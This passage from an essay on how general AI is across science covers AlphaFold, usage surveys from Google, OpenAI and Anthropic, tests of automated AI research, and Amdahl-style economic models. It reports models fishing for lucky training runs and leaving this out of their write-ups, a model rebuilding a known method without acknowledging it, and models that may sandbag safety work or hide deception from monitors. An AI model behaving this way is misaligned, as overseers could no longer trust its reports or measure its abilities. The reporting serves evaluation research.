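| Crystal stability | About 48,000 stable crystals, plus calculations | The energy of an arrangement of atoms | A quantum-mechanical calculation |
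| Best drug for a patient with schizophrenia | Separate trials with hundreds of patients each | Improvement in a condition defined by its symptoms | Weeks of observation per patient |

Psychiatry meets none of the conditions well. Nobody can observe, also, how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. In 2024 Adam Chekroud and colleagues reported in *Science* that models trained on one schizophrenia trial predicted outcomes well within that trial but did no better than chance on patients in other trials.

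Money alone doesn't explain the gap. If it cost $5,000 to treat and follow each patient (an assumed figure), 170,000 patients would cost $850 million, a twentieth of what the protein structures cost. Psychiatrists would still have to agree on what to measure and keep measuring it the same way for years. Structural biologists did the equivalent when they required structures to be deposited and checked them. In *The right questions for AI in biological research*, Yates also concludes from AlphaFold that further breakthroughs depend on choosing which data to collect and how to curate them.

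A specialised model is possible when a field meets the three conditions, but the model's value depends on how closely the score matches what people want. The match is very close in weather, fairly close in protein structure, and loose in materials.

### General models as rivals and as users

General models have already replaced some specialised ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used one system for geometry and another that wrote proofs in Lean. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. However, people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025 a version of Gemini, the company's general model, scored 35, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. This version had received extra training in mathematics,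 so it wasn't purely general.

General models could replace specialised ones more easily in mathematics because people write it down as text, which language models can learn from. Weather records and protein alignments are mostly numbers and codes, and a general model trained on every meteorology textbook has still not learned from 40 years of hourly measurements. In such domains, it makes more sense for the general model to call the specialised one as a tool. This can take very little computation, since for most known proteins the general model only has to look up AlphaFold's prediction in a database.

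James Zou's group at Stanford gave agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o the task of designing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against new variants of the coronavirus. The project, called the Virtual Lab, was published in 2025. The agents chose to combine a specialised model that suggests mutations, a version of AlphaFold that predicts how two proteins fit together, and a program that estimates how tightly they bind. People made and tested the 92 designs, and two of them bound to recent variants better than the original nanobodies did. The project needed both GPT-4o to plan the work and AlphaFold to predict the fit, because neither model could have done both.

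Whether such a combination counts as general depends on how generality is measured. A laboratory that wants nanobodies has no reason to care which component supplied the skill. If generality is measured by counting domains, each good tool makes the system more general. By Chollet's stricter standard, which concerns unfamiliar tasks, the tools add nothing, because someone prepared each one in advance for a single task.

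The stricter standard is the better guide to which fields AI will reach next. A system that does well in twenty fields because it has a tool for each gives little reason to expect success in a twenty-first. Skill in using tools is more promising, because a model that can learn an unfamiliar tool from its manual and tell when to distrust the output could do the same in many fields. Judging AlphaFold's output, for example, means checking the confidence scores, remembering that some confident placements are wrong, and asking whether the protein's default shape is the relevant one. But a general model choosing a drug for a patient with schizophrenia has no comparable tool, and building one would still require following thousands of patients.

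## Usage records and surveys of scientists

AlphaFold is one tool in one branch of biology. To study how scientists in general use AI, economists have used AI companies' records of people's requests, as well as surveys in which scientists describe their own work. This evidence covers many fields, but it measures use and opinion, and a field can use AI heavily without producing validated results any faster.

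### Google's records and survey

Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined three sources of data. One was a sample of about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026, according to Axios' *Google* (2026). The sample included every kind of use, so the researchers had to pick out the scientific work. A program first removed schoolwork and everything unrelated to a job. A filter then kept only interactions from occupations in which research is concentrated. Many people in those occupations aren't scientists, so another program looked for research among their requests. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that data analysis and modelling accounted for 42 percent of the interactions and research communication for 14 percent.

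The second source was the inventory of 2,600 specialised models. Codreanu and colleagues describe these and language models as complements because scientists use them for largely different tasks. In economics, two goods are complements if having one makes the other more valuable. This is true in some cases, such as when a language model writes code to sort thousands of AlphaFold structures and so makes them more useful. But the difference in tasks doesn't prove it in general, since a laboratory also uses its centrifuge and its accounting software for different tasks, and neither makes the other more valuable.

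OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) describes how, in chemistry, a general model plans the steps of a project and runs the software, while a specialised model predicts how a molecule will behave. It also reports that a general model that could query the US government's biological databases directly got the best results on a benchmark of 1,600 genomics questions.

The third source was a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and they used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Hall notes that the survey recruited through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a shift towards safer questions and more insights from other fields, which a model trained on text from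 every field should be able to provide.

Not all of the extra research has led to results. While 41 percent of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, only about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

A laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow whether or not the laboratory is speeding up. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and could test all ten, and one in ten turned out to be right. With AI, it thinks of twelve a month but can still test only ten, so after a year it has 24 untested hypotheses. If it picks which ones to test at random, it will still confirm an average of one a month. If AI also helps it choose, so that 15 percent of the tested hypotheses are right, it will confirm an average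 of 1.5 a month with the same number of experiments and the same backlog.

Backlogs of untested ideas may shrink where scientists test ideas by writing and running programs, because AI speeds up the testing as well as the generation of ideas. The figures for all 637 scientists combine this group with scientists whose experiments are slow, such as those who must wait for mice to age.

### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

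OpenAI's study, by Liao and colleagues, covers 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a programme that offers researchers free access to ChatGPT. They worked in biology, chemistry and materials science, computer science, earth and planetary science, engineering, mathematics, and physics. In the summer of 2026, they sent more than 580,000 messages about their research to ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

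Reading and learning made up 28 percent of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication another 27 percent. Each scientist counts equally in these averages, regardless of how many messages they sent. In ChatGPT alone, without Codex, the two shares were above 35 and 30 percent, respectively.

Scientists in every field read and write, so a model can be useful to all of them even if it isn't good at every science. A model that summarises papers on enzymes and earthquakes equally well saves time in both fields, though scientists still have to purify the enzymes and record the earthquakes.

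OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists and asked how long work of the same quality would take them without AI.

| Activity | Estimated time without AI, as a multiple of time with it |
|---|---|
| Research software and code | 2.83 |
| Developing ideas | About 2 |
| Research tasks overall | About 1.9 |
| Research administration | 1.35 |

Of the eight activities in the survey, coding had the largest gain, and running a program gives an immediate but partial check on the model's output. Administration had the smallest gain, although it requires the least scientific expertise. A small gain therefore does not always mean that a task is too hard for the model.

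Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests. The share was 38 percent for writing, and 34 percent for research software and for the analysis of evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often on requests that required more scientific expertise. This may be because the models were weaker at such work or because scientists are more particular about it. The most common difficulty in the survey was the time needed to check and correct outputs, which 45.4 percent of respondents named.

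About 68 percent of the scientists sent at least three messages exploring or refining research ideas, but such requests made up only 7 percent of requests to ChatGPT. In 23 percent of the messages about ideas, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose a research question. In most of the others, the scientist gave it a specific question to work on or an existing idea to improve.

Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, told Nature that using AI for ideas could concentrate research on the same popular topics (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). Liao said that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

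### How expectations differ between fields

To compare fields, OpenAI asked the scientists to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimate how long it would take with AI. Half expected four to seven years, and about 22 percent expected three years or less. Liao and colleagues found that 31 percent of respondents in mathematics and statistics were in this most optimistic group, compared with 28 percent in computer science and 10 percent in engineering.

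These percentages come from few people. If the 250 scientists who answered were spread evenly over seven fields, each field would have about 36. Then 11 mathematicians and 4 engineers would be optimists, and a few different answers could have closed half or most of the gap.

The order is plausible, because engineers have to build and test what they design. But engineers might also be less optimistic because they think AI is bad at engineering, and the question did not ask for their reasons.

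Of the scientists surveyed, 98 percent expected AI to bring the discovery forward at least somewhat. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that this is a forecast, not evidence that research has already sped up. OpenAI sorted the 367 reasons that respondents wrote down, and 52 percent were about finishing research tasks faster, 23 percent about finding more promising questions, and 14 percent about exploring a wider range of questions. The optimism therefore rests mainly on finishing tasks faster, which can speed up a field only as far as its slowest steps allow.

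### Where scientists use Claude, and where they don't

Records from a third company, Anthropic, show more clearly how use differs between fields. Its *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and others, analyses 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. A language model assigned each session to one of 34 fields and to a research task, and the researchers saw only these labels.

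Fields with more researchers generally had more sessions, though not in proportion. Computer scientists are 4.3 percent of the world's researchers, but their field accounted for 11.9 percent of sessions in the ordinary Claude app and 32.7 percent in Claude Code, the version for programming. Mathematics, statistics and the social sciences also had a larger share of Claude app sessions than of researchers, while chemistry and medicine had a smaller share.

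Differences within fields suggest that AI use depends more on how much of the work happens on a computer than on the subject. Computational biology and computational neuroscience were heavy users of AI, although both belong to sciences that do much of their work in laboratories. Robotics was too, and although it deals with physical machines, it also involves a lot of programming.

Anthropic also compared the use of Claude with the time researchers spend on each kind of task.

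| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Researchers used the Claude app for writing twice as much as the share of their working time spent on writing would predict, but for gathering data only 0.4 times as much. They rarely used Claude to collect clinical or biochemical data, which requires patients or samples, but their use of it to gather data online could exceed that task's share of research time.

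Anthropic had a language model rate how well AI could in theory perform each research task. The highest-rated fifth of tasks had about twice the use in the Claude app, and four times the use in Claude Code, that would be expected from their share of research time. The lowest-rated fifth, which contains most of the physical tasks, had almost no use. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they find hardest.

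The 528 scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked ideas and hypotheses as most important to their results, followed by data gathering. These are the two tasks in the table for which they used Claude least. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists possible reasons for the low use in developing ideas. Some scientists may prefer to do it themselves, some may think AI is bad at it, and some may do it during sessions that the classifier labels as data analysis. In Claude Science, a separate product for researchers, ideas made up 8 percent of sessions, slightly more than their share of research time. The share of sessions spent on ideas evidently depends partly on which product scientists use.

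Most of these measurements depend on language models. One model sorted the sessions, another rated the tasks, and the estimates of research time come from a database built with a model. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026) reports that the classifier identified the field correctly in 83 percent of 5,000 artificial test transcripts and the task in 69 percent. The main patterns hardly changed when Anthropic kept only the sessions classified with high confidence. Errors of this size could make comparisons between similar tasks less reliable, but they are unlikely to produce a fivefold difference between laboratory work and writing.

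### What biologists and mathematicians disclose

Published papers offer evidence from outside the companies' customer records. In November, Mantell and Stewart reported Epoch AI's finding that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Biologists use the language models to review literature, write and code, among other tasks.

Acknowledgements probably understate the use of language models. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told Nature that scientists use AI in writing far more often than they admit, even though most journals require a statement. A biologist who bases a result on an AlphaFold structure has to name the tool so that others can repeat the work, but they can repeat it without knowing that a chatbot corrected the grammar. If scientists disclose both at nearly the same rate, language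 models are probably used more.

The finding supports Codreanu and colleagues' division of labour, but it also means that biologists use general models largely for work that every scientist does. They still use specialised tools for tasks specific to biology, such as predicting a protein's shape.

Epoch AI tracked disclosed AI use in mathematics preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and describes AI's role in them as growing. A disclosure can refer to the proof itself or to polishing the English, and the number of disclosures can rise because authors have become more willing to report what they were already doing. Disclosures are therefore hard to compare across fields unless someone separately counts the papers in which AI supplied the main argument.

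### Can scientists judge their own productivity?

The hours saved and the speed-ups are the scientists' own estimates. 许 reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts these estimates, because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse at it. The scientists in OpenAI's study had signed up for an AI programme, and those in Anthropic's survey were mostly active users. Someone who tried a chatbot, got poor answers and gave up would be missing from the usage records and from most of these surveys.

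Google's and OpenAI's estimates sound very different but are compatible. Suppose a scientist spends eight hours a week using AI on tasks that would take 1.9 times as long without it. Those tasks would otherwise take about 15 hours, so AI saves about seven. In a 40-hour week, those seven hours allow at most 21 percent more work of the same kind. Nearly doubling the speed of some tasks can therefore mean about a fifth more work over the whole week, though not necessarily more results.

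All three companies sell the models they studied, so they benefit from evidence that scientists find the models useful. They also published unwelcome results, including the growing backlogs and the burden of checking. Outsiders can't check the classifications. To protect the scientists' privacy, OpenAI's team did not read the messages, so no person could confirm that a message labelled "ideas" was about ideas.

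A survey that didn't draw its sample from an AI company's customers supports some of these findings. In June 2024, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) invited every employee of the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, two large German research organisations, to answer questions about AI. The 6,215 researchers who replied in full were broadly representative of the two organisations. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that 43.2 percent of them used AI to write code, one of the two most common uses.

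The same paper helps explain why coding spread so widely. In a 2014 survey of 417 British university researchers, 56 percent developed their own software, and a fifth of those had no training in it. A model that programs well could help many of them, whatever their field.

The German survey predates the reasoning models that began to appear in September 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to current use. It is more useful as evidence that scientists in many fields were already using AI for tasks common to those fields before any model could settle a famous conjecture.

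### Missing ability or slow experiments?

If limited generality were holding back the laboratory sciences, AI would do worse at the same task in those fields than elsewhere. For example, it would analyze a chemist's measurements less well than an economist's similar data. Chemists would then use AI less even for desk work, and few of the hypotheses AI suggested would be worth testing, so coming up with good ones would remain the bottleneck. If slow experiments were the cause, AI would speed up chemists' desk work about as much as economists'. Chemists would use it less at the laboratory bench than at their desks, and untested hypotheses would pile up.

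| Evidence | If AI lacks ability in laboratory sciences | If experiments are slow | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in computer-based parts of those sciences | Low | High | High in computational biology and neuroscience |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses | Little change | Grows | Grew for 41%, shrank for about 25% |
| Main bottleneck | Stays at ideas and analysis | Moves to experiments | Moved downstream for about 44% |
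| Use in physical tasks | Low | Low | Almost none |

Slow experiments explain the data better. The clearest evidence is that some scientists said the bottleneck had moved to later stages, which they would have had little reason to say if AI had not helped their thinking. But fewer than half of the scientists reported such a change, and the combined figures don't separate laboratory scientists from the rest.

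The low use in physical tasks doesn't help to decide, because a language model can't hold a pipette however much it knows about chemistry.

A defender of the limited-generality explanation could also dispute the rest of the table. Computational biologists spend much of their time programming, so their heavy use of models may only show that models are good at programming. A system that was excellent at programming and copy-editing but had no scientific judgement would be useful in all 34 of Anthropic's fields and would produce much the same usage records, despite having little generality.

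Backlogs are open to a similar objection. They could be growing because AI suggests many plausible but poor hypotheses, in which case faster experiments would mostly produce more negative results. This is a realistic possibility, because Epoch AI found that models showed weak judgement when it gave them its own staff's work.

To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers in several fields could test equal numbers of hypotheses from AI and from experts, without knowing the source of each, and compare how often they turn out to be right. If the AI's hypotheses succeeded as often as the experts' in chemistry and biology, the model would not be what limits those fields. Gary Peltz's liver experiment made this kind of comparison, but with only five drugs. Usage records can't be used for this comparison because they don't include later laboratory results.

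## Tests of whether AI can automate AI research and so widen its own abilities

Usage records describe only the models scientists have now. A model that suggests poor chemistry hypotheses could have a successor that suggests good ones, and AI companies hope to build successors faster by automating AI research. If they succeed, AI would only need to become good at AI research, because it could then help build systems that are good at other fields.

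In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good's argument began with a machine that was already general. The current version, usually called *recursive self-improvement*, can begin with a specialist:

1. AI systems can do all the work of AI research, or enough of it to speed the field up greatly. (Empirical)
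2. Faster AI research produces better AI systems sooner, including better AI researchers. (Empirical)
3. The improvements extend to domains in which AI is now weak. (Empirical)
4. A system that performs well in most domains is general. (True by definition)

Therefore, AI's limited generality will not last.

The conclusion is only about AI's abilities, and slow experiments would take just as long even if it is true. Premise 2 could fail if companies run short of computing power for experiments, or if good ideas become harder to find. Most direct tests so far have been of premise 1.

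### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test Epoch AI built around a paper that two leading models had never seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to do everything from finding an idea to coding it, running experiments and deciding when to stop.

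Epoch compared each model's improvement with SDPO's. On a generous reading, Sol's method delivered 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, and counting only legitimate improvements, it delivered 15 percent. Sol also seems to have copied the useful part from earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models' write-ups suggested otherwise. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, and some runs looked better by chance. If a method does nothing and results vary randomly, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its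 own at all. Anyone who relied on these agents would have to check all their research, which would use up much of the time the agents saved.

The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, so Epoch could test whether knowing the method was enough to reproduce its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as coming up with one.

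Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research. Their test is severe, though, because it compares one attempt by each model with a project successful enough to become a paper. Most new training methods that people try also fail, and Owen and Bye don't say how often a human team with the same budget would have matched SDPO. The test also used only one target, so it's unclear whether the models would do better on another kind of innovation.

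### Uneven abilities within AI research

Models do much better when people supply part of the project. To separate the choice of experiments from the coding, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had each tested model choose the experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems, while a second agent, the same for every model, wrote the code. Each run stopped after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the same problems and used the best human attempt at each as the baseline.

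The score is a compute multiplier, so a researcher who matches the expert's result with half the experimental computing scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models in Epoch's main test, which may explain part of the contrast. It also received a fixed problem and a working coder, while Sol and Fable had to find a promising approach and build it themselves.

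In the same experiment, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores have not risen any faster. Both can be true when extra computing adds little to a score. If doubling the computing raises a score by only two points, then a model that scores four points higher has made the same gain as four times the computing would give.

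Other researchers have tested whole projects by judging the finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that chose a topic, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a machine learning workshop. The workshop accepts 70 percent of papers, so this was a low bar. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* criticises blind peer review as overstretched and partly random, and proposes "shadow evaluations" instead. An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer. They know the problem better than any reviewer, but they may favour their own approach. The first two evaluations led to a newsletter article titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

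Internal OpenAI records show that its agents' research abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed about 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Tests can check much of coding, but an easy check doesn't guarantee success, even in the field where developers have trained models hardest and where models are supposed to do best.

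In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Judging by the figures above, a system can do some work of that length and still fail more than half of a set of tasks that take an afternoon. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

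Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. The list is most useful for finding work that benchmarks omit. For example, a high score on a coding benchmark is very little evidence that AI can coordinate five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

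### Tasks without an answer key

METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some measures but remained weaker on work that required judgement.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. However, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and rated models of a year ago "clearly below the bar". Presumably, a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to use. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

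Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Running a test suite a thousand times takes little effort, but an experienced researcher has to read every proposed evaluation, and researchers may disagree about it. Evidence on judgement will therefore probably remain scarcer than evidence on code.

### How much has AI research sped up?

Partial automation can still speed up a field. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff to estimate this effect at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. The published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities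 Index.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see an unchanged pace of progress apart from one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

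Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress (half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2).

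Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the amount of work, so tripling progress takes nine times as much work.

Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine from a range of assumptions, then raises it to about ten because of this effect.

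Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because on the half-and-half assumptions METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies anything from 2.6 to 25 times as much work. Staff reports are also poor evidence, as METR (2026) argued in May when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and noted that its earlier research had found such answers hard to calibrate.

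Thomas Kwa, also of METR, points out that if non-coding work takes up half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of it, even infinitely fast coding can only double the number of projects a researcher can complete. A much larger speed-up would mean that AI also helps with the non-coding work, or that researchers can partly replace that work with more code and more experiments.

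Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the forecasts that extend such trends. At an 80 percent success rate, benchmark-based estimates of task length were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap seriously weakens the case that agents will soon take over year-long projects. It matters less for METR's estimate, because agents can speed research up considerably by doing many short tasks that people then assemble.

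Premise 1 is therefore partly true. AI very likely already speeds up AI research, but it can't yet do the work alone, and people still supply much of the judgement about what is worth doing.

### Would better AI research produce broader AI?

METR's measurement can't establish premise 3, because an index that combines many benchmarks can start rising twice as fast even if only a few domains improve. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming.

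Some discoveries in AI research would help in nearly every domain. For example, a training method that needed a tenth as many examples would be most valuable where examples are scarce, and would remove much of the disadvantage Sutskever saw in how models generalise. Others help only where feedback exists. SDPO, for example, uses a model's mistakes, so something has to detect them first.

For schizophrenia drugs, a data set the size of AlphaFold's would require 170,000 patients. A better method might need only 17,000, but doctors would still have to treat and observe them all. An automated AI researcher could reduce the amount of data a field needs, and perhaps design the study, but it couldn't work out the patients' responses by computation alone.

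Law and accounting are more promising, because an AI doing the research could produce much of the practice material itself. Claude Opus 5.5 has written artificial tasks that made another model better at handling long documents. But each new domain also needs a good test of success, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If models can't write good tests, people will have to write them for each domain, and training will again favour the domains where tests are easy to write.

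In its 2026 account of recursive self-improvement, Anthropic treats the skills it tracks as rising together. On that view, the domains where AI is weak today will catch up without much special effort. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that AI's performance on tasks nobody can verify follows a lower curve.

A lower curve for tasks whose answers a machine can't check could mean a delay or a growing gap. Suppose models can handle 16-hour tasks when a machine can check the answer and one-hour tasks when it can't, and that the length of the checkable tasks doubles every four months. If the length of the uncheckable tasks doubles just as fast, it will reach 16 hours in 16 months, and the recursive argument still holds with a short delay. If it doubles once a year, it will take four years. By then, if the trend continues, models will handle checkable tasks more than 4,000 times as long as they do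 now, and AI will have become more uneven.

METR's results support Ord about the level. They are weaker evidence about the slope, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year is real progress but can't be compared with a doubling time. Naam found that the gap between forecasts and OpenAI's internal work widened between June and October 2026, which supports the idea of a growing gap. However, four months is a short period, and real work differs from benchmarks in many ways besides being hard to check.

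TasteVal offers some support for Anthropic's view. Researchers have long cited "taste" as a skill that is hard to measure, but Sherburn scored part of it by whether the chosen experiments succeeded. Developers can train a model on anything they can score this way. The set of verifiable tasks can therefore grow, and AI could help enlarge it. This will be much slower in fields where an experiment takes months than in AI research, where it may take hours.

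### Automated safety research

Safety research has the same division between measurable and unmeasurable work, and it allows a closer comparison because both kinds use the same code, models and computers.

Some AI research suits an automated researcher well. For example, an agent might have to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. If the agent has a test that counts flattering answers, it can try a remedy, check whether the count falls, and try again.

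Choosing what to work on is harder to score. Suppose experienced researchers label the better proposal in each of 100 pairs, and a model agrees with them on 58. Guessing would usually give about 40 to 60 matches, so the model may have no skill at this.

The labels are also opinions, so some of the model's "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, and that uncertainty is part of what makes the skill hard to train. A similar task in capabilities research, predicting which of two ideas will score higher on benchmarks, has more reliable answers because anyone can run both ideas and compare the scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems sometimes outperformed human experts at this task.

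Chan and colleagues add that safety research may be harder to speed up because a model that hides its misbehaviour will appear to improve. If an AI agent lowers a model's deception score, the model may have become more honest or only better at avoiding detection. A slow training program has no comparable way of appearing fast. There is little data on whether safety research is falling behind, and Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether AI has raised the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams.

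### When a model could do better but doesn't

Models may also score low in safety research because some of the work involves building things that look harmful, such as a model trained to evade monitoring. A model that has learned to avoid harm might refuse to do this work or quietly do it badly.

Suppose a model can complete 30 percent of a set of coding tasks, but completes only 20 percent when the instructions describe them as safety research. Someone who saw only the second figure would underestimate the model's ability by a third.

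Nearly every comparison between domains assumes that models try equally hard in all of them. Testers can see refusals and blocked answers, but deliberately poor work can look the same as lack of skill. They can check for it by presenting the same task under different descriptions. The same check would be worthwhile in virology or weapons-related chemistry, where a model might also hold back because of the work's apparent purpose.

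Sabotage would be easier to spot on a test where the model picks the better of two proposals. To choose the worse one deliberately, a model would have to recognise it, and if it did so consistently, it would score far below 50 percent. Guessing often produces a score just below 50 percent. But a model that made little effort would also score near 50 percent, so such a score can't show whether the model was unwilling or unable to do better.

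### If capabilities research speeds up more

Suppose each new generation of models needs new safeguards, and the models and the safeguards each take a year to develop. If AI then doubles the pace of capabilities research but makes safety research only 20 percent faster, new models will appear every six months and new safeguards every ten months. After two and a half years, a company will have five new generations of models but safeguards for only three of them.

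Chan and colleagues describe several ways such a gap could grow. Automated researchers produce more code and experiments than people can review, and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to notice errors. Faster progress also makes each decision matter more, because the next model may be a larger step than the last.

Automation could also help with oversight. Agents leave detailed logs, which are easier to audit than a person's unrecorded reasoning, and researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on oversight. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. That argument is more plausible for failures that someone has already defined and can measure than for failures nobody has noticed yet.

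A company can also slow down or assign more of its computing power to safety, but first it has to know that the gap exists. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare how far AI has automated safety and capabilities research, using tests, staff surveys and, where they have the resources, randomised experiments.

Slow safety research would also limit how widely people can use AI outside the AI industry. A mathematician can use a proof from a dishonest model if the proof checker Lean accepts it. A doctor who asks for a treatment plan has no such check and depends on the model to report its uncertainty and failed attempts. Sol and Fable 5 did not reliably do so in Epoch's test.

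## Economic models of progress when AI helps with only some tasks

Even a capable and honest AI system may be able to do only part of a job. How much the whole job speeds up then depends mostly on the part that remains. For tasks done one after another, suppose AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast. The job now takes (1 − f) + f/s of its old time, so

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up one part of a process is limited in its effect by the time the other parts take. If design and testing each take half of a project and AI makes only design ten times as fast, the whole project runs 1.8 times as fast. If design takes no time, the project runs twice as fast.

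| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Within a field, *s* is how good AI is at the tasks it can do, and *f* is how much of the work those tasks make up. Once *s* reaches about ten, a project gains far more from a higher *f* than from a higher *s*.

### When one input can stand in for another

The formula assumes that each result needs a fixed amount of every task. Real projects have some slack. A chemist who can afford few experiments may think harder about which ones to run. Economists measure this slack by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that people use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent. The standard formula for output *Y* from inputs X₁ and X₂ keeps σ constant:

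Y = [a × X₁^ρ + (1 − a) × X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *a* is the weight of the first input. In this example, the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, and only one then increases.

| Elasticity σ | Output when one input rises tenfold | Output when it rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
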